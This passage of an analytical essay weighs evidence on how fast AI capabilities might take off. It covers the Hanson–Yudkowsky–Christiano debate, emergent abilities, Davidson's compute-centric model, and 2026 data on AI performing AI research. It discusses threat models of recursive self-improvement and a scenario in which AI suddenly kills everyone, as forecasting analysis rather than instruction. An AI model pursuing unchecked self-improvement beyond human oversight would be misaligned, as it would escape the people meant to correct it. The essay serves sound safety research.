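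Narrower scales and larger budgets therefore reduce the 50 years to about seven, which leaves a factor of a little over two between chess and the bar exam. This calculation is rough because it compares computing power used during play with data used in training, and a chess rating with a bar exam score. A factor of two is well within its likely error, so pretraining as a method may explain little of the difference in speed.

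Programming gives stronger evidence of a faster rate. OpenAI's models rose from a Codeforces rating of 392 with GPT-4 to 2724 with o3 in about two years. That is roughly 1,200 points a year, about 30 times the rate in chess. However, o3's rating came after a lot of reinforcement learning, and programming is one of the skills developers have tried hardest to improve.

The same uncertainty applies to the recent pace across domains. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep doing so once the share is large.

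Pretraining is also one reason budgets grew. Investors pay for billion-dollar training runs partly because one model can be useful in so many fields, and nobody would have spent that much on a better chess program. Pretraining therefore probably did speed up the crossing of the human range, mostly by attracting more money and spreading the results across fields.

General pretraining probably sped up progress most in fields that had almost no AI research of their own, because they went from making little progress to improving at the rate shared across skills. Fields that already had good specialised systems gained much less. In chess, for example, o3 was playing at a rating of perhaps 1200 in 2025, almost two decades after the specialised engine Rybka had passed the best human.

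## What simultaneous gains say about fast and continuous takeoff

People argued about how AI would progress long before one model could pass exams in both law and biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson made written predictions early enough to compare with what happened. They disagreed about whether AI would gain its skills separately or through a few general methods, and whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly.

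| | Gradual progress | Sudden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Skills built separately | Hanson | Isolated breakthroughs, as in Go |
| Skills gained through general methods | Christiano | Yudkowsky |

Simultaneous gains in many fields are evidence about the rows of this table, but much weaker evidence about the columns, because a general model can improve slowly at everything.

### Hanson's case for separate skills

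Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008 in blog posts that they and colleagues later collected in a book. Much of the debate was about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because he suspected that a lack of knowledge held AI programs back more than poor architecture (their basic design) did.

In December 2008, Robin Hanson defended CYC, a project to write down common-sense facts by hand for computers to use, on his blog Overcoming Bias. CYC's founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so people had to enter facts until programs knew enough to read for themselves. In the blog's comments, a reader quoted Hanson as expecting AIs that could use CYC to come well before AIs that could use ordinary writing. Another reader asked whether anyone really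 imagined an AI skipping such databases and going straight to Wikipedia, books and the open web, which are roughly the sources GPT-3 was later trained on.

Hanson also argued from the history of innovation. A small team sometimes makes a big advance in a single product, but most progress comes from many small improvements. A nation combines the work of so many firms that no single advance matters much to its growth. After DeepMind's success at Go, he argued on Overcoming Bias that an AI competent at nearly every mental task in the economy would have the scope of a nation rather than a product. If so, a great many teams would build it, and none would get far ahead of the others.

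Hanson returned to the subject in 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, an Overcoming Bias post about Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. One critic objected that in deep learning, a system trained as a whole usually beats one assembled from parts. Hanson replied that people have repeatedly overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms and large programs without much structure. He expected AI systems with much broader abilities to need much more internal structure than the systems of the time.

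### Yudkowsky's case for a few general methods

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also do chemistry and build nuclear power plants. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but can do neither. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can add many skills at once. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used this history to argue about how much ability an AI might gain by working on its own design.

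In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. The program became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. It also had a simpler design than earlier versions of AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to mean that accumulated human knowledge and the need for many specialised parts would prevent rapid gains across several domains. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earlier versions without drawing on centuries of human knowledge about Go.

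He acknowledged that the program wasn't a general AI and that Go is unusually well suited to self-play. The speed had surprised him too, and he had lost money betting against it.

### Christiano's case for general but gradual progress

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Growth could still become explosive a few years later, so he doesn't expect decades of gentle change. That would be a fast but continuous takeoff in the terms of *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, with growth speeding up along a single curve.

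His argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. The same reasoning applies to investment. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one that transforms it, and made a fortune.

Christiano thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide to AI takeoff because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. AI developers are trying to build useful systems, so he expects them to introduce general ability as soon as it helps, while it is still weak.

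In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long commentary on the essay, which he and Christiano then discussed. Yudkowsky objected that a small difference in technology can make an enormous difference to its effects, as in a nuclear reactor. Suppose we start with 1,000 neutrons, and each leads to k neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, there are almost certainly none left if k = 0.999, but about 22 million if k = 1.001. An AI improving itself might cross a similar threshold.

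The value of k can still rise smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, so the example doesn't require a break in the technology. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how long AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy without being able to set off an explosion. Christiano expects this period to last years. Yudkowsky thinks it could be too short to matter, or that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from having much economic effect. In 2021, he thought the most likely future was one in which the economy grows at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

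### The narrow human range

Yudkowsky's claim that the human range is narrow gives him another reason to expect sudden progress. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws intelligence as a line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. Nick Bostrom uses a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises the reasoning that, by measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between mice and chimpanzees.

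If AI moved along this line at a steady speed, it would be worse than everyone for a long time and then pass everyone almost at once. It wouldn't spend years being "employable but cognitively limited", in the words of AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, which rejects the argument.

Language models have been in roughly that condition for more than three years. People used GPT-4 for paid work in 2023, and in 2026 the best models still got only about half marks on simulated company acquisitions. This counts against the strong version of the claim.

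A defender could reply that language models don't belong on the line, because they know far more than any person but are worse than a child at some things. Bostrom himself distinguished narrow abilities from general intelligence, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes him as saying that many machines and animals are already superhuman in narrow domains. But then the line can't be used to predict how quickly language models will overtake the best people.

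### One model with many skills

The success of general models is strong evidence against Hanson's expectation that skills would be built separately. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in most of the exams OpenAI tried, and OpenAI didn't have to build one system for law and another for biology. Even if a model contains thousands of largely separate skills, as the quantization model suggests, one training run produces them all.

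But Hanson was right that knowledge was a bottleneck. GPT-3 got nearly all its skill from things people had written, although AlphaGo Zero had done better without human knowledge. Language models combine the simple, general design that Yudkowsky expected with the accumulated human knowledge that Hanson thought would matter. Hanson and Lenat were mainly wrong about how computers would acquire that knowledge.

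Hanson's best reply today is probably that developers rely on more than the pretrained model. They buy practice tasks for particular jobs from many companies, and they connect models to search engines, spreadsheets and other tools. This looks somewhat like the economy of specialised suppliers he described. The main difference is that much of the suppliers' work ends up in a single set of weights, so a few developers can collect the gains from all of it.

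Simultaneous gains across skills don't favor either Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's, because both expected general methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as inheriting the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, who had expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, a prospect that looked less likely as machine learning advanced.

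### How well OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. For the loss, OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however large C became. The team fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the full run began, it used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

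A prediction of loss doesn't tell us what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's short Python problems. This time it used models with at most a thousandth of the computation, and the formula

−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

where E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Here is an invented example in which all the problems are equally hard and each tenfold increase in computation reduces the left-hand side by 40%:

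| Computation, relative to the final model | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1/100 | 1.80 | 17% |
| 1/10 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 52% |

Someone who saw only the smallest and largest models would think the skill had appeared suddenly, but the developer could train the models in between and see steady progress.

OpenAI's actual predictions were less complete than this. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method also requires small models that solve a problem at least occasionally, so it can't be used to predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model can.

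Some abilities didn't follow the trend. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that decline.

On balance, the predictions favour Christiano, because they show a smooth relationship between computation and at least one useful skill. Yudkowsky can reply that his argument doesn't require the loss to be unpredictable. He accepts that some part of the process is always continuous, and doubts only that a smooth improvement in technology produces a smooth change in the world. OpenAI's formula doesn't predict the loss at which a model could take over AI research.

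Progress that is smooth as computation increases can still be sudden over time. A developer that jumps from the first row of the table to the last in one step will surprise everyone else. Christiano responds that if the models in between are valuable, somebody will usually train and sell them first.

### Whether jumps in ability are real

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, scores rose by 15 percentage points from GPT-3 in 2020 to the better version of GPT-3.5 in late 2022, or about six points a year. GPT-4 added another 26.5 points within a few months, which would have taken more than four years at the earlier rate.

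That is a substantial jump, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI also didn't publish a forecast for the exams, so we can't tell whether it could have predicted the result from its smaller training runs.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above some size did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

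Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its progress looked smooth. More than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match.

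This explains many of the jumps without making them unimportant. A tax return with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the harsh score may be the one that matters to a user. For takeoff, what matters is whether people can see the jump coming, and later work gives a mixed answer:

- Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models stayed at chance on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.
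- Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that emergence gradually disappeared as they gave models practice at the type of test.
- Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned weaker models on a task to predict when stronger ones would manage it without that help. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much computation.

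A factor of four is useful but much smaller than the factor of 1,000 for HumanEval. Christiano seems right that many sudden gains have a gradual cause. But people often find a measure that shows the gradual progress only after the gain has surprised them, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### How Yudkowsky and Christiano read the new models

In his 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". It covered a wide range of subjects because it had memorised patterns from huge datasets, but he thought it was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He also said that many skills had seemed to "click" at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

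Elsewhere that year, he said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He was surprised by how little complexity a system needed to begin generalising, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computation. But he also concluded that if scaling alone could take AI to human level, the world might spend a while with capable AI before any rapid self-improvement began, which supports Christiano's view. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would get.

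Around the same time, Christiano argued that growing revenue from general AI was already evidence for slow takeoff. He expected revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He took the fast view to mean that revenue would stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. He guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion. That would rule out the first two of the six steps, leaving two-thirds of the fast view's probability and raising the odds of slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2.

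The same calculation gives a stronger result in 2026. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times reported that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Their combined total is over $100 billion, or four steps out of six, which triples the starting odds of slow takeoff. Someone who began at 50% would now be at 75%.

The weak point is the revenue range of $10 million to $10 trillion that Christiano assigned to his opponents. One critic who expected a fast takeoff said he could make no prediction about language models based on his view, because he didn't think they were early versions of the AI that would take off. Christiano answered that if such models transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff anyway. This is a good answer if revenue reaches the trillions, but at $100 billion the critic can still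 say that language models are an ordinary, very successful technology.

### Tests that could separate the views

Christiano's own test hasn't produced a result, because world output hasn't doubled in four years or in one. Both he and Yudkowsky would expect ordinary growth before a takeoff. A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling would show that Christiano was right, but if AI kills everyone before a four-year doubling happens, no one will be alive to observe the outcome.

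They did disagree about one event that has since happened. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Google DeepMind's model reached the gold standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, but the bet was about progress in mathematics, which can be fast even in a gradual takeoff.

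Evidence on self-improvement points somewhat the other way. Christiano predicted that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, working under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Still, if this counts as mediocre self-improvement, it has already lasted longer than a month. Yudkowsky could reply that it doesn't count until AI can do the work without people, and the share rose fast enough over six months that his concern remains reasonable.

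Hanson expected no single team to get far ahead, and so far none has. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of model ability and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. This fits Hanson's and Christiano's views better than it fits a scenario where one laboratory suddenly gets far ahead, although Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to happen until AI is more capable.

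Hanson has also said what evidence would change his mind about large, sudden advances. After DeepMind's success at Go, he asked for a dataset showing that some kinds of AI software are unusually general and progress in unusually big steps. He later suggested checking whether a few machine-learning papers receive an unusually large share of citations. Citations don't measure generality, so they could support his view that progress comes in small steps even if he is wrong that skills are separate.

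Robin Hanson estimated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away, and he doubted that it would arrive without much warning. In a later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every 15 years. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, even though Hanson expects it to involve the whole economy.

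The most useful new evidence would come from developers' forecasts. If a large training run produced abilities far beyond those forecast from smaller runs, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A series of accurate forecasts, covering professional work as well as short programs, would favour Christiano's. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would register such predictions before large runs and hoped other developers would do the same. Unless developers publish their predictions, outsiders will find it hard to tell a real break in the trend from a long gap between releases.

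## How breadth of ability changes models of takeoff length

A forecast of takeoff length depends on where takeoff is defined to start and end. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies would profit from handing a task to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year. His takeoff therefore ends at about human level, where takeoff as defined earlier begins. He expects the step from human level to far beyond it to take less than a year.

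AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. AI in 2026 is probably well short of that level, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue is only about 1% of $10 trillion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But Davidson's measure is what AI could do, so slow adoption may explain part of the shortfall.

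### The effective-compute gap

Davidson's model ranks tasks by how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do them. As training runs grow, AI becomes able to do tasks higher in the ranking. The effective-compute gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do only the easiest 20%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times as much), but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

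The length of takeoff is the gap divided by the speed of crossing it:

years = gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

If the effective compute of the largest training run grows tenfold a year, it takes four years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude and two years to close a gap of two.

Tenfold a year is close to the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these gains multiply to 12- to 15-fold a year.

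Davidson expected slower growth, starting at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falling to 0.4 once developers could no longer greatly increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single run. At an average of 0.5, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to close. He then allowed for AI to automate part of the research and the wider economy, which speeds up later progress. With his best guesses for every input, takeoff took about five years. In 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years.

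Davidson used his judgement to adjust these results for factors the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. His final median estimate was three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

The evidence for a gap of four is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would be a gap of about five. Comparing human intelligence with brain size suggests a gap of about two, but people's abilities are much less uneven than AI's.

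### How breadth narrows the gap and unevenness widens it

The size of the gap depends on how spread out the tasks are in the ranking. Here is an invented economy with ten equally valuable domains. The figures are the orders of magnitude of effective compute, beyond today's models, at which AI could automate a given share of the economy:

| Pattern | 20% | 90% | 100% | Gap from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
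| Domains spread out | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Domains close together | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Close together, except one | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

General pretraining could move an economy from the first row of the table to the second. If skills transfer between domains, or if one training run supplies the separate skills that many domains need, AI becomes good enough to automate those domains at about the same time. At one order of magnitude a year, takeoff then lasts two years instead of four.

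The third row has the same gap as the first, although nine of its ten domains are as close together as in the second. This is because Davidson's endpoint is 100%, so the hardest domain determines the length of takeoff. Measuring to 90% instead would give two years for both the second and third rows. Most of the economy would change equally quickly in both cases, which is easy to miss if we look only at the full gap.

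Bringing domains closer together can also delay the end of takeoff. In the second row, AI automates little until it's three orders of magnitude beyond today's models, so it contributes little to research before then. In the first row, it starts helping much earlier. Davidson finds that if the requirement for human-level AI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings human-level AI sooner.

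A domain's small share of the training data could open a large gap. If a domain with a tenth of another's share needs a training run with ten times as many tokens, and developers also make the model ten times larger, the run takes about a hundred times the computation. This increase of two orders of magnitude is half of Davidson's best-guess gap. Developers can avoid much of it by changing the data mixture, but only if more text from the domain exists. Davidson's model doesn't include data as a separate input, so it can't represent a domain in which no amount of computation makes up for missing text.

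The reliability a task requires also affects when AI can automate it, even within one domain. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that extending METR's curve from a 50% success rate to 99% makes the time horizon about 100 times shorter, though METR has little good data at such high success rates. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches 99% reliability on tasks of a given length more than two years after it reaches 50%. Companies could therefore automate jobs that tolerate mistakes well before similar jobs that don't.

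Ho also argues that AI hasn't automated email, even though models write good emails faster than anyone, because models often lack information the sender has, such as what two people agreed over lunch or which job offers the sender would consider. A larger training run doesn't fix this. Someone has to record the conversation and give the model access to it, which raises problems of privacy and security.

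### Why the slowest skill limits the total

Tasks are complements when doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half spent writing code and half choosing experiments and checking results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. That is much less than the average speed-up across the original 100 hours, which is 5.5 because half the work is ten times faster and half is unchanged.

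| Share of work that AI makes ten times faster | Average speed-up | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. AI with wide but incomplete ability therefore speeds up a project much less than its average ability suggests, and the last few skills add much more speed than their share of the work would suggest. For example, if AI works ten times as fast as people, going from automating 90% of the work to automating all of it nearly doubles the project's speed. Bottlenecks can thus make the early part of takeoff disappointing and the end of it abrupt.

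Davidson's bottlenecks are milder than this. He assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage in another, as when a team runs many more simulations because it has few good ideas about which one to run. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks multiplies output by two to eight, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by four to 64. The lower figures come from moving people to the remaining tasks, while the upper figures also require unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The upper figures use an exponent of 3, which is Davidson's guess from evidence that he considers only weakly relevant, and a small change to it would alter them a lot.

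Anthropic has already hit a bottleneck of this kind. As Claude writes more of the company's code, people can't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### How much of AI research AI now does

Skill at AI research matters most for the length of takeoff, because automating this research speeds up progress in everything else. Davidson assumes that research on software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to automate 40% of the cognitive tasks in this research.

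Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 sounds similar but measures something different. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Claude "leads" a piece of work, at AL4, when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. None is at AL5, which would require Claude to identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without a person. Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages.

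AI can lead a large share of the work without making research much faster. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, reaches a higher figure based on the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He had to assume that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

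Both figures could still be right. A researcher who does twice as much may still have only the same number of chips for experiments, so the research as a whole speeds up by less than double. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments and ideas are strong complements, more AI researchers won't help much without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from four AI developers between 2014 and 2024, but the results were inconclusive.

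Company surveys are poor evidence either way. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and criticised the staff survey's small sample and framing, among other things. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

Spending on AI has risen much faster than these estimates of speed. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but the chart doesn't measure what they produced.

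In direct tests, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The Decoder describes a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People and their tools had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% took $2,500 of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, enough for about 4% at the human rate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help to pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers see AI taking only the low-hanging fruit.

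### When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

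The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from the historical relationship between scores and computation, in which a tenfold increase in computation adds about 15 points. The condition holds if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. At this threshold, each point leads to a 15% gain in efficiency, which adds about one more point.

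Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the engineers probably overestimated, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

But the average may hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would average 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. In a METR research note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over this period, and almost no evidence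 about 2027.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might improve only some skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the wider economy. AI could rapidly get better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as speeding up code, while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to measure. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all skills.

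Acceleration in research could also stop early. If training requires two processes that each use half the computation, making one of them ten times more efficient makes training only 1.8 times more efficient overall, as in the coding example. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the part that limits the rest.

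### The case for a short takeoff and the case for a long one

The case for a short takeoff assumes that AI will become good enough at all the skills of AI research at about the same time, and that progress in AI research will then spread to other domains. AI doesn't have to be good at nursing or translating Icelandic to start the feedback loop. Once it can do all of AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses, perhaps by designing models that need less text to learn a subject. The gap between the easiest and hardest domains might then matter little, because AI would cross it much faster than today's rate of one order of magnitude a year.

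Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving along with coding. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of Claude models' and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But these are single decisions, and a good research programme requires many of them over months, with no quick way to tell which were right.

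The case for a long takeoff rests on the assumption that at least one essential skill will stay behind and that the others can't make up for it. That skill could be part of research, such as recognising which unusual idea is worth a year of work. AI research would then speed up severalfold but still be limited by how fast people could do the remaining part. The skill could also be outside research, in a domain where AI needs data that nobody has collected or experience in the physical world. In that case AI might transform mathematics and programming years before it could automate every job.

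The length of each round of the feedback loop also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If a new model takes months to train and test, even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for it. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this argument rules out only the most extreme takeoffs.

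The evidence from 2026 fits a long takeoff better, because research still depends on people to set priorities, review code and supervise. But it doesn't show that these tasks will remain hard for AI. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and under Amdahl's law, automating the last few tasks would bring the largest gains. Someone who expects AI to automate those tasks within a year of the rest should expect a much shorter takeoff than someone who expects it to take a decade, even if they agree about what AI can do today.
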